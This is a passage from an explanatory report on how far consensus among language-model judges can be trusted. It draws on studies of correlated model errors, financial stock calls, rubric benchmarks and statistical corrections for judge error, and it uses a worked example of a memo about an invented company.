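| Models with one another | 0.755–0.781 |
| Each model with the final human labels | 0.524–0.597 |
| Majority of the three models with the final human labels | 0.568 |
| The two researchers, before they discussed their labels | 0.588 |

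The models' majority label was no closer to the human label than the best single model's label was. A newer Gemini model with maximum reasoning also made no difference, scoring 0.594.

The models mostly erred in the same direction. Whichever other label the researchers had chosen, the models' most common mistake was to diagnose a gap in understanding. They did so in 61% of their verdicts on procedural slips, although the sample contained only six slips. The researchers labelled 21 exchanges as having too little information for a diagnosis, while each model gave that label to only 9 or 10. In one of those 21, the recording cut out partway through a pupil's division and the final answer was unrecoverable, but all three models diagnosed a gap in understanding.

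### When the human label may be wrong

A model that disagrees with a human label has not necessarily made a mistake, because the label may be wrong. The two researchers initially disagreed on 29 of the 100 exchanges, and their kappa was about the same as the models' kappa with the final labels. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used disagreement between models and human labels to search for labelling errors, and used experts' labels to decide which side was right.

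Random labelling errors would not explain the pattern Cohn and colleagues found, because such errors would make the models appear to err in many directions instead of mainly one. A bias shared by the two researchers could explain it, for example if both were too quick to call a transcript uninformative. The interrupted recording is stronger evidence against the models, since anyone can read the transcript and see that the answer is missing. It is harder to settle whether a completed wrong answer reflects a slip or a misunderstanding, because that depends on what the pupil was thinking.

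The study is therefore good evidence that models can agree with each other more than they agree with careful readers. It is weaker evidence of how often the models were wrong, and Cohn and colleagues advise against treating either side's labels as the truth when experts agree only modestly. A useful next step would be to have new experts choose between the two diagnoses in each disputed case, without knowing which came from a model.

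Faulty labels can also inflate measured error correlations. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and defined each model's error as the difference between its rating and a person's. The errors of two models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. But if a person had rated a good candidate too low, every model that rated the candidate accurately would appear to make the same error.

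*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, where the error is the forecast probability minus the outcome. When an unlikely event happens, even excellent forecasters will all have given it a low probability, so their errors will be similar. Part of the correlation therefore comes from the events themselves rather than from shared mistakes.

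Models also share errors on questions where the correct answer is hardly in doubt. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge simple claims such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". The models' errors on these claims had a correlation of 0.28, although pairs of models seldom accepted the same false claim.

### Why errors coincide

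Liu's panel did well even though its four models had an average error correlation of 0.47, higher than the 0.39 among Kohli's judges. A correlation of 0.47 makes the four models worth only about 1.7 independent votes. The form of the answers explains the panel's result better than error correlation does, because models can give many different wrong answers to a mathematics problem, while Kohli's judges had at most two wrong labels to choose from.

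Models can make the same mistake even when a question has several wrong options. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model correctly answered 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not show which one was right. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models were all wrong on 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems, where each question has only one possible wrong answer.

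Another likely cause is that judges all read the same text. A plausible false claim gives each of them the same wrong answer to accept, whereas a model that works from the question alone has to make the mistake itself. *JuryProbe* (2026) tested panels that checked claims without a reference. In its two main tests, the judges' failures to spot false claims correlated at 0.40 and 0.37, and the panels wrongly agreed 3 and 18 times as often as expected by chance. But none of these studies had the same panel solve and judge the same questions, so it is hard to separate the effect of reading a shared text from that of having few possible answers.

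Shared training data probably contributes as well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that large training sets contain many factual errors, which models may reproduce, and that later training removes some common misconceptions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* also suggests that similar architectures and training on similar kinds of human feedback contribute. These explanations are plausible, but the evidence is indirect because no experiment here trained models on different data and compared their errors.

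Step-by-step reasoning does not necessarily make models' errors more independent. When Kohli asked the nine judges to reason this way, their error correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46 and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors only slightly. In Kohli's study, error correlations were about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and averaged 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, led by Claude and Gemini at 0.60. A panel with only the best judge from each family was worth 1.93 votes, slightly less than the full panel.

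Gorbett and colleagues found a larger difference in correlation but little practical benefit from pairing models from different families. They used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of classifier, the error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another type, the share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). How often two models accept the same false claim also depends on how often each is wrong, so a more accurate second model may help more than one from a different company.

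A bank could instead choose models by how differently they write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models' replies to the same chat prompts by compressing them in pairs. Replies with similar structure take up less space when compressed together than dissimilar ones do. Pairs of models with less similar replies shared slightly fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Panels of five models chosen for variety gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable panels. Tieman and Markou think the gain was modest partly because the models varied little, even across 20 providers. They suspect that similar training data and methods have made the models alike, and that training one model on another's outputs may have contributed.

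### Where financial analysis fits

A financial synthesis involves several kinds of questions, so the panel's agreement can be strong evidence for one sentence and weak evidence for another. None of the studies above used financial reports, so the comparisons in this table are analogies.

| Question about the example company | Possible wrong answers | What settles it | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
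| What was operating profit in each year? | Many | Arithmetic on the filing's figures | Liu's mathematics problems |
| Is it true that operating profit rose? | One | The same arithmetic | Gorbett and colleagues' true-or-false claims |
| Why did the margin fall? | A few plausible explanations | Interpretation, if the filing allows it | Cohn and colleagues' tutoring exchanges |
| Does the evidence support "temporary"? | One | An expert's reading | Kohli's sentence pairs |

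Agreement should be most useful for the first question, provided each model works from the filing without seeing the memo.

For true-or-false claims, a bank can catch some shared errors without knowing the answer. It can ask each model separately whether "operating profit rose" and "operating profit did not rise" are true. If two models accept both statements, they have both accepted the same false one. Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions exposed 30–78% of the shared errors in models' written verdicts, depending on the data and after correcting for a tendency to answer yes. The check misses a shared error when the models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

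Explaining the lower margin is more like explaining a pupil's mistake. The filing may support several explanations or none, and the models may tend to favor the same one, particularly if management suggests it. They may also rarely answer that the filing doesn't settle the matter. If so, three models that attribute the lower margin to a temporary rise in costs could simply be repeating the most familiar explanation, and a fourth might well do the same.

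Models can also agree on a conclusion but give different reasons for it. One model might call the margin pressure temporary because it predicts that costs will fall, and another because a low-margin contract is about to end. A bank that compares only the conclusions would count this as agreement, although the end of the contract would also reduce revenue by 40 million.

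## Consensus tested on financial judgements

Three studies from 2026 tested agreement among models on financial material. One compared it with analysts' verdicts on research reports, one with later share prices, and one with payment experts and transaction records. Share prices are a stricter standard than analysts' verdicts because they move regardless of the analyst's or the model's judgement, while an analyst can overlook the same omission as a model.

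### Three models and three analysts

To validate the judges for FinResearchBench II, Luan and colleagues had three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) and three analysts mark the same 4,052 items. Each item was a yes-or-no criterion applied to one report.

| | Analysts unanimous | Analysts split | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models unanimous | 2,867 (2,829 same verdict, 38 opposite) | 569 | 3,436 |
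| Models split | 245 | 371 | 616 |
| Total | 3,112 | 940 | 4,052 |

The paper's headline figure of 98.67% covers only the top left cell, the items on which the models were unanimous and the analysts were too. There, 2,829 of 2,867 verdicts matched. A bank that relies on the models can't identify these items without asking analysts. When the models were unanimous, the analysts all agreed with them on 82% of items, all disagreed with them on 1%, and were split on 17%.

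When the analysts split, two of the three may still have sided with the models, so a split doesn't mean the models were wrong. The majority verdicts of the two groups matched on 90.42% of all items and differed on about 388. The models were unanimous on between 38 and 388 of the items where the majorities differed, so the analysts' majority opposed between 1% and 11% of the models' unanimous verdicts. On the 1,185 items where at least one group split, the two majorities matched only about 70% of the time.

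Disagreement among the models helped predict disagreement among the analysts, who split on 60% of the items that divided the models and 17% of those on which the models were unanimous. But the models were unanimous on most items, including 61% of those that the analysts disputed (569 of 940). A bank that sent an analyst only the items that divided the models would review 15% of all items and find 39% of the disputed ones.

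On the same data, the models had a small lead over the analysts in pairwise agreement. A model and an analyst agreed on 84.8% of items on average, and two analysts on 81.1%. But the lead almost disappears if the analysts' figure is calculated from the table, assuming every verdict was a yes or a no. All three pairs of analysts would then have agreed on the 3,112 unanimous items and one pair in three on the other 940, for an average of 84.5%. Missing verdicts might explain the difference between the two analyst figures.

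### Criteria that come from the reports

Luan and colleagues wanted to show that models could choose the benchmark's criteria without analysts. They took 104 questions from users of a financial research service and collected reports on each question from ten products. Models then wrote criteria from those reports, about 139 per question.

Requiring the three judges to be unanimous on all ten reports removed 74% of the criteria, but occasional disagreement is enough to cause a loss that large. If judges are unanimous on 85% of single verdicts, and the verdicts are independent, they will be unanimous on all ten reports only 0.85¹⁰ = 20% of the time. Many of the rejected criteria may have failed because of a single report. Repeated runs of the same judge disagreed more often on insight than on following instructions, so the filter probably removes a larger share of the criteria that call for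 interpretation.

A second filter removed 1,056 criteria that every report met and 31 that every report failed. Removing them makes sense for ranking, because they don't separate the products, but it also hides any failing that all the products share. Suppose all ten reports on the example company omit the non-recurring contract. Models that write criteria from those reports may never write one about the contract. If one did write "discloses the non-recurring contract", every report would fail it and the filter would remove it.

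A common error could even earn marks. Suppose six of the ten reports wrongly say that operating profit rose, and a model turns this into the criterion "explains the growth in operating profit". The judges could easily agree on which reports meet it, and only some reports would, so the criterion would pass both filters. The accurate reports would lose a mark. The judge's prompt contains the user's question, the report and the criterion, but no filing. A unanimous verdict can therefore show that a report makes a point, but not that the point is true. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that their "gold" label doesn't prove each criterion correct.

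The ranking of the ten products barely changed when the researchers removed any one judge (the rank correlation with the original was 0.988). Google's product stayed in third place without the Gemini judge. No single judge's preferences seem to determine the ranking. This check can't detect an error that all three judges make, because the remaining two would still make it.

One of the users' questions asks whether a particular share will rise or fall the next day. The benchmark grades the ten answers without checking what the share did.

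### Three models that nearly always said Buy

Zhang's *Unanimously Bullish* tested daily stock calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek against later prices. From February to November 2026, Zhang's trading system asked each model separately about 24 large US-listed stocks, most of them in technology. A call counted as right if the price had moved in the predicted direction about 20 trading days later.

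When all three models gave a Buy or Sell call on the same stock on the same day, the calls were nearly always all Buy. In calm markets, which Zhang defines as periods when the Nasdaq-100 had not fallen over the previous month, 97.0% of these cases were unanimous Buys. After a fall, 95.6% were. On the 177 occasions with a known outcome, the majority was right 59.9% of the time and the average model 60.1%. If three models of that accuracy had been independent, their majority would have been right 64.9% of the time. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent votes.

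That correlation is almost unavoidable when models make the same calls. On a Buy-or-Sell question, two models that give the same answer must be right together or wrong together. Suppose each is right on a share $a$ of occasions and they give different answers on a share $d$. Both are then right on $a - d/2$ of occasions, and the error correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{d}{2a(1-a)}$$

With 60% accuracy and different answers in 2% of cases, the correlation between the models' errors is 1 − 0.02/0.48 = 0.96. The correlation therefore tells us little beyond how often the models agreed, and it doesn't explain why they did. Errors would be highly correlated whether three models said Buy without reading anything or three careful analysts each found good reasons to buy. Cohen's kappa for the calls themselves was only 0.64, and it depends on a handful of Sells.

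The 97% figure also excludes Holds. Claude made 1,109 Buy or Sell calls, DeepSeek 746 and Gemini 685, but all three made a Buy or Sell call on the same stock on the same day only 189 times. For at least 83% of Claude's calls, one or both of the other models made no Buy or Sell call. If a bank counted a Hold as disagreement with a Buy, it would probably find far less unanimity.

Rising prices make Buy calls look good, because a rule of always calling Buy would be right whenever a stock rose. Across all the stocks and days in the ledger, stocks rose 53.2% of the time in calm markets and 61.9% of the time after a fall. The unanimous Buy calls were right 61.9% and 69.0% of the time, which beat that rule by 8.7 and 7.1 percentage points.

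That gap may be slight evidence in favour of consensus. In calm markets, only 48.1% of all Claude's calls and 49.7% of Gemini's were right, so the Buys on which all three models agreed may have been better calls. But only 155 unanimous Buys had a known outcome and market regime, and many covered overlapping periods, so they amount to far fewer than 155 separate tests. The comparison also doesn't adjust for how strongly these stocks move with the market. Zhang proves that if models' shared bias towards Buy becomes strong enough, the accuracy of their unanimous Buys falls to the proportion of stocks that rise.

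Over the whole period, 54.0% of Claude's calls were right, but a simulated portfolio that bought on each of its Buy calls and never sold lost 11.7% of the money it spent, because the period ended in a sharp sell-off.

The little useful information in the models' calls may have come from DeepSeek's dissent. Sells made up 27.5% of DeepSeek's calls, compared with 8.5% of Gemini's and 1.8% of Claude's. On days when a larger share of DeepSeek's calls were Sells, the Nasdaq-100 tended to do worse over the next 20 trading days (correlation −0.35). Zhang describes this result as borderline, and it is based on a median of four DeepSeek calls a day.

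All of this comes from one ledger that one person kept. Zhang chose the stocks, added some of them during the period, and observed only one sell-off. The study is good evidence that three models from different companies can behave like one voter, but much weaker evidence of how often they do so with other stocks, prompts or markets.

### Preferences that models bring with them

Models might agree on Buy because they share a preference for buying. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 427 companies that had been in the S&P 500 for five years. A separate model wrote equal numbers of arguments for buying and selling each company's stock, each predicting a 5% price move. Six models then chose to buy or sell ten times per company, with the arguments shuffled each time, and the researchers repeated the whole procedure three times.

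The evidence was balanced, so a model without a preference should have bought about half the time. The table shows the paper's scores as approximate shares of buy decisions.

| Model | Technology companies | Model's least favoured sector |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 96% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 62% |
| Qwen3-235B | 75% | 58% |
| Mistral Small | 69% | 51% |
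| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 39% |

Five of the six models leaned towards buying in every sector, while GPT-4.1 sold more often than it bought in seven of the 11. Five models favoured technology over all other sectors, and all six favoured the largest companies over the smallest.

All six models favoured contrarian arguments, which predict that recent losers will recover, over momentum arguments, which predict that winners will keep rising. Most models changed their decision in fewer than 60% of trials, even when the arguments against their preferred view predicted a 15% move and those in favour predicted only 5%.

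A lean towards buying is defensible, because shares have tended to rise over the long run. But if three models share it, their unanimous Buy may be weak evidence about the company they have just read about. Zhang's 24 stocks were large and mostly in technology, where these preferences were strongest.

DeepSeek doesn't fit this explanation well. It was among the models most inclined to buy in the test by Lee and colleagues, but it was the main seller in Zhang's ledger. The versions and prompts may have differed, so a preference in one test does not reliably predict behaviour in another.

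*Your AI, On a Dial* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that such a lean can change a decision. The researchers ran the same test on five open-weight models, then adjusted a single neuron, an internal value that a model calculates as it processes text. This made each model more or less inclined to buy, although the evidence stayed the same. When they set the neuron so that buying and selling balanced, 29.6% of Qwen3-8B's decisions and 32.5% of Llama 4 Scout's changed. The models' written reasons also emphasised different evidence. Several memos may therefore reach the same conclusion because of a common lean, even if the reasons they give are plausible.

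Models' shared preferences go beyond large technology companies. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for five recommendations on questions about investing, and 41% of the lists included AI. Because there is no correct rate at which to recommend AI, they also had the models estimate salaries, which they could compare with official records. The models overestimated pay by an average of 11.0% for AI jobs and 3.5% for closely matched jobs outside AI, and all 11 erred in the same direction.

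Models agree on some investment questions and differ on others. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) asked GPT, Gemini and Llama models about themselves as investors. Nearly all their answers described a long-term investor, but GPT and Llama differed significantly on every question about risk tolerance. *Generative AI-enhanced Sector-based Investment Portfolio Construction* (2025) found that all 12 models cited diversification as a reason for their stock choices, but only a few favoured equal weights for similar companies. A panel of models may therefore agree on whether to buy a share but disagree on how much of it to hold.

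### Opinions in the text that models read

Models can also agree because they have all read the same opinion. *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) gave 18 models 8,868 analyst reports and asked each model for its own rating of the company as bullish, neutral or bearish. The first sentence of each report stated the analyst's rating, which was bullish in 72% of reports and bearish in 0.3%. Hu and Zhao also rated the companies by their later share returns, which made 30% bullish, 40% neutral and 30% bearish.

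Most of the models gave the same rating as the analyst at least 90% of the time. GPT-5.1 matched the analyst on 94.6% of reports and GPT-4.1 on 95.9%, so the two must have agreed with each other on roughly nine reports in ten. Both were right about 33% of the time, the same as the analysts and below the 40% that answering "neutral" every time would have scored.

Hu and Zhao then removed the sentence with the rating. GPT-5.1 still matched the analyst on 87.4% of reports, probably because the rest of the text supported the same conclusion. When they replaced the rating with a false one, GPT-5.1 gave the false rating 34% of the time. It had disagreed with the analyst on only 12.6% of reports when no rating was stated, so the false rating must account for much of the 34%. The rate for other models ranged from 11% to 60%.

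A panel that reads such a report may largely repeat the analyst's opinion, once for each model.

### Payment experts and payment records

Payment records offer a steadier standard than share prices, at least for judging how risky a type of business has been. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used them in a study at Visa. Payment companies assign each merchant a category, such as grocery store or dating service, and some categories have more fraud and disputed payments than others. Five models each described five levels of risk and named three example categories for each level, using a public list of category names but no payment data.

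The same five models then scored all five sets of descriptions, including their own, on a ten-point scale. Each repeated its scoring ten times. A panel of 26 experts from the payments industry scored the descriptions on the same criteria without knowing which model had written them. The third column below is calculated from the scores and differences in the paper.

| Model that wrote the text | Its own score | Average from the other four models | Average from the experts |
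|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.08 | 9.39 | 8.88 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.80 | 9.13 | 8.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.34 | 8.57 | 8.20 |
| Grok 4 | 9.08 | 8.37 | 8.05 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 8.52 | 8.31 | 7.73 |

Across all 25 combinations of judge and writer, the models scored the texts an average of 0.46 points higher than the experts. Hiding the writers' names reduced the gap only to 0.43. Yet when each text's average included only the other models' scores, the five texts ranked in the same order as they did by the experts' averages. A bank could have used this panel to choose the best text, but a pass mark of 8.5 would have accepted Gemini's text, which the experts gave an average of 8.20.

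GPT-5.1 and Claude each scored their own text about 0.3 points lower than the other judges did. Compared with the experts' scores, GPT-5.1's score for itself was almost exact and Claude's was 0.20 too high, while Gemini and Grok overrated themselves by more than a point. GPT-5.1 also scored Claude's text at 9.02, fairly close to the experts' score. A bank that corrected each judge towards the panel's average would have made the scores that GPT-5.1 and Claude gave themselves less accurate.

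The experts' scores are opinions too, and the study covers only five texts. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the models' risk levels with four years of payment data. For each category, they combined fraud, disputed payments, returns and similar measures into one risk score. They calculated how closely each model's ranking of its categories matched the data.

The rank correlations were 0.77 for Claude, 0.69 for Gemini, 0.61 for Grok, 0.56 for GPT-5.1 and 0.49 for Perplexity. Only Perplexity's was not statistically significant. All five models placed grocery stores at the lowest risk level, which matched the data, but some placed categories with low measured risk at the highest level.

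This checked what the models wrote rather than how well they judged. Wang and colleagues argue that it also supports the judging, because Claude ranked first with the judges, with the experts and on the payment data. But the judges and the experts both ranked GPT-5.1 second, and it came fourth on the payment data. With only 15 categories per model, the difference between GPT-5.1 and the models above it could easily be chance. The payment data therefore show that models know a good deal about merchant risk, but not whether the judges' consensus was right.

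### Facts, interpretations and forecasts

Agreement can separate good verdicts from bad ones only if models disagree more often about the bad ones. On rubric items, the models disagreed 15% of the time, and the analysts were also much more likely to disagree on those items. In Zhang's ledger, the three models almost never split between Buy and Sell, so their agreement could hardly separate good calls from bad ones. If three models all expect the example company's shares to outperform, a bank has little more evidence than if it had asked one.

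The results are more encouraging for interpretation. If three judges all accept the case for calling the margin pressure temporary, experienced analysts will probably accept it too, though some may not. The merchant study suggests that the panel may still score the analysis too generously. Neither study shows whether such a judgement is true, since both relied on experts' opinions.

None of the three studies tested whether a panel can catch a false statement by checking it against a filing. FinResearchBench II's judges could agree that the memo discusses operating profit without noticing that it misstates whether profit rose or fell. The best evidence that agreement helps with questions of accuracy still comes from mathematics problems, where each model works out its own answer.

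## Checking a judge against experts and outcomes

Suppose a firm has 1,000 model-written reports and can pay for 100 expert reviews. If the experts grade 100 whole reports, they will spend much of their time on figures that a program could check. The firm can save that time by first splitting each report into its components and having a program check the figures.

| Component | Check on all 1,000 reports | What the experts do |
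|---|---|---|
| Facts | A program compares figures with the filing; a judge with a reference answer checks the rest | Approve the references |
| Calculations | Code recomputes them from the filing's figures | Decide which conventions are acceptable |
| Omissions | A judge looks for items on a prepared list | Look for anything missing in 100 reports |
| Interpretive judgements | A judge gives a provisional verdict | Grade them in the same 100 reports |
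| Forecasts | A program records the date, benchmark and horizon | Nothing until the outcome is known |

In the memo about the invented company, the code would flag "operating profit rose" as false without a panel vote. The weak point is extraction. If a model pulls the wrong year's revenue from the filing, the code will use that wrong number in its calculations, so someone should check a sample of the extracted figures.

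Experts should mark the reports separately before they discuss them. *Thomson* (2026) recommends this order in its appendix on expert labelling, and suggests discussing only selected disagreements. The choice of raters also matters. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared one judge's scores for news summaries with two sets of human ratings, and found a correlation of 0.55 with experts and 0.04 with crowdworkers. A firm that validates its judge with junior staff may learn little about whether senior analysts would agree with the judge.

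The firm needs to know from the 100 reviews how often the judge accepts reports that the experts would pass and how often it rejects reports that they would fail. A correlation can't replace these two rates, because a judge that is too generous can still put the reports in the right order. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 judges with three human annotators on 1,994 answers, some of them about company filings and earnings calls. Of the 36 judges whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human average, nine still agreed with the humans less than the humans agreed with one another.

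### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Suppose the judge passes 80% of the reports, and the firm knows that it accepts 95% of good reports and rejects 60% of bad ones. The 80% therefore contains 95% of the good reports and 40% of the bad ones. If $\theta$ is the true share of good reports,

$$0.80 = 0.95\,\theta + 0.40\,(1-\theta)$$

$$\theta = \frac{0.80 + 0.60 - 1}{0.95 + 0.60 - 1} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} = 73\%$$

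Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and adds a confidence interval. The interval here is wide, roughly 60% to 85% if the firm measured the error rates on 73 good and 27 bad reports.

Most of that width comes from having only 27 bad reports. The 60% rejection rate could easily be 42% or 78%, and the corrected pass rate would then be 59% or 79%. Dividing by the denominator, 0.55 here, also nearly doubles any error in the numerator. The denominator shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse at telling good reports from bad ones, which magnifies the error further.

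The firm would have done better to ignore the judge. If experts reviewed 100 randomly chosen reports and passed 73, their verdicts alone would give an interval of about 64% to 81% for the share of good reports. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad reports must be right more than 85% of the time before its corrected score can improve on the experts' labels alone. A judge that is right 90% of the time improves on them when between 17% and 83% of reports are good. None of the seven judges they tested on human votes comparing chatbots met the formula's condition for improving on the labels, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

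The correction is more useful when the firm already has labels, say from last quarter's audit. It remains valid if the share of good reports has changed since then, provided the judge's two error rates have not, which is a strong assumption. If the firm has switched to a new writing model, and the judge rejects only 40% of that model's bad reports, the same 80% pass rate implies that 57% of the reports are good. A firm still using the old error rates would report 73%.

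*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which correcting for a judge's errors made the estimate less accurate. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. After a correction that used the same error rates for both models, Gemma was 33 points behind, and the entire confidence interval showed it behind. The judge was far worse at spotting Gemma's errors than Qwen's. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model and publishing them with their margins of error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead lets the error rates differ between types of output, which would suit a firm whose judge is better at assessing analysis of retailers than of banks.

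### Correcting with a random audit

A different correction uses the gap between the judge and the experts on the same reports. Suppose the judge passes 78% of all 1,000 reports. On 100 chosen at random, it passes 80 and the experts pass 68, so it is 12 points too generous there. Subtracting this from the overall rate gives

$$78\% + (68\% - 80\%) = 66\%$$

This is the difference estimator, the basis of a method called prediction-powered inference. It measures the judge on current reports, so it works even if the judge's error rates have changed since an earlier audit. But the reports used for this measurement must be a random sample. If analysts choose the ones that look suspicious, the measured gap will probably be too large.

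The margin of error depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree on individual reports, which can't be worked out from the totals of 80 and 68 passes. If the experts reject 15 reports that the judge passed and pass 3 that it rejected, the estimate is 66%, give or take about 8 points. The experts' grades alone give 68%, give or take 9 points. If the experts instead reject 22 reports that the judge passed and pass 10 that it rejected, the totals are the same, but the margin grows to about 11 points, which is wider than the margin from the experts alone.

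Both corrections turn out to be versions of one formula. Each starts from the experts' pass rate and adjusts it by $\lambda$ times the difference between the judge's pass rate on all the reports and on the audited ones:

$$\hat\theta = 0.68 + \lambda\,(0.78 - 0.80)$$

The firm's estimate is 68% with $\lambda = 0$, which ignores the judge, and 66% with $\lambda = 1$, which gives the difference estimator. Fiedler shows that correcting for error rates is equivalent to setting $\lambda$ to 1 divided by that correction's denominator. In the version with 15 and 3 disagreements, the denominator is about 0.49, so $\lambda$ is about 2 and the estimate is 64%. The margin of error is smallest, at just under 8 points, when $\lambda$ is about two-thirds, which gives an estimate of 67%. PPI++, a refined version of the method, sets $\lambda$ to minimize the margin of error, so it falls back on the experts'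 labels when the judge is poor.

PPI++ did best in Fiedler's tests. In the biology comparison, it correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated the lead as 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and the true difference lay outside its interval.

These methods correct an average but don't change the verdict on any individual report. In the example with the 73% estimate, the judge passes 800 reports, of which about 691 are good and 109 are bad. The firm now knows roughly how many bad reports passed, but not which ones, so the memo could be among them. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) tries to estimate how far one can trust a panel's decision on a single item.

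### How many expert reviews a judge can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, even the best possible unbiased correction can at most halve the number of expert labels needed, however many reports the judge grades. A firm that would need 100 expert reviews without such a judge would still need at least 50 with it.

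To see why, suppose 90 of every 100 reports are good. Even a judge that passes everything then agrees with the experts 90% of the time. One that makes its ten mistakes in a different way can be more useful. The value of its verdicts depends on their correlation $r$ with the experts' verdicts, and 100 expert reviews combined with them are worth at most

$$\frac{100}{1 - r^2}$$

reviews without a judge. If the judge wrongly passes five reports and wrongly rejects five, this comes to about 125. In the best case it catches all ten bad reports and wrongly rejects ten good ones, and 100 reviews are then worth 180. Dorner and colleagues show that $r^2$ can't exceed one half when the judge's agreement rate is no higher than the model's own success rate, so the figure can't exceed 200.

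In practice the saving is usually smaller. When Dorner and colleagues tested leading models of 2024 as judges on exam questions and chat answers, the gain stayed below a factor of two in nearly every case, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model it graded. The main exception was Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The firm's own audit fits this pattern. The theorem does not apply to it, because the judge agreed with the experts on 82 of 100 reports while only 68 were good, but the 100 expert reviews are still worth at most about 148.

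The limit is higher when checking is much easier than writing. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. A judge with a reference answer for operating profit may well be that accurate, since it mostly has to compare two numbers. Judging the claim that the margin pressure is temporary is about as hard as writing it, so the firm should expect the limit to stay close to two. The theorem also assumes the firm picks reports for review at random. Smarter sampling might do somewhat better, although it seldom added much in the tests by Dorner and colleagues.

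Dorner and colleagues also show why a high agreement rate is a poor guide to rankings. A judge that agrees with experts 90% of the time could overstate one model's pass rate by 10 points and understate another's by 10. Without further information, we could be sure which model is better only if the judge's pass rates for the two differed by more than 20 points.

### Choosing and rotating the judges

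The firm can also use the audited reports to choose a panel of judges, without taking more of the experts' time. It runs each candidate judge on the same 100 reports and records which of the 32 bad ones each judge passes. Suppose two judges each pass 12 bad reports. If they pass the same 12, requiring both to approve a report gives no more protection than using one. If only five are on both lists, requiring both to approve would cut the number of bad reports that get through from 12 to five. With only 32 bad reports, this is a rough guide, and the firm should confirm it on a later audit because the best pair out of many will have been partly lucky.

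Measured errors are a better guide to choosing model judges than brand names. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks outside finance: checking facts against evidence, checking mathematical solutions, reviewing code and spotting common misconceptions. After adjusting for model ability and task, they found no clear sign that models from the same family shared more errors on bad items than models from different families. Asking one model three times and taking the majority vote barely helped. It reduced the average loss from wrong decisions by only 0.001, on a scale where wrongly rejecting every good item counts as a loss of 1.

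Judges also differ in how strict they are. Having five judges grade every report evens this out but takes five times as many judge calls. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) propose rotating the judges instead, so that each grades 200 of the 1,000 reports and their differences in strictness cancel out in the average. They tested this on general chat questions with five models that served as both writers and judges. With five judge calls per question, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about which model was best 51% of the time. Using all five judges on one answer reduced this to 27%, and rotating them over five different answers reduced it to 20%.

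Rotating judges suits a firm that wants to compare two writing systems, but it is a bad way to decide whether to release a particular report, because that report might get the most lenient judge. The standard in this test was the panel's average, so rotation does not correct a bias that all five judges share. Payzun and colleagues give another reason to rotate. When developers tune a system to one judge, its scores can rise without any improvement in the reports. Changing judges and adding some human spot checks makes such tuning harder.

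### Splits and unanimous verdicts

Since split votes are a warning sign, the firm will want experts to review many of them. But it should not spend its whole review budget on them, because the judges won't split over errors that they all miss.

Suppose three judges unanimously approve 800 reports and split on the other 200. The experts review 50 random reports from each group and pass 45 of the unanimous ones and 25 of the split ones. The plain average is 70%, but this gives the splits too much weight. The right estimate is

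$$0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 82\%$$

The audit of the unanimous group is important despite the group's 90% pass rate. If one in ten unanimous approvals is wrong, 80 bad reports will go to clients, almost as many as the 100 among the splits. Even if the experts found nothing wrong in 50 unanimous approvals, as many as 6% of the 800, or nearly 50 reports, could still be bad.

### Setting the voting threshold

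For most firms, approving a bad report and rejecting a good one have different costs, but a majority vote gives both errors equal weight. Li and Hai therefore choose the number of approvals required based on its expected cost.

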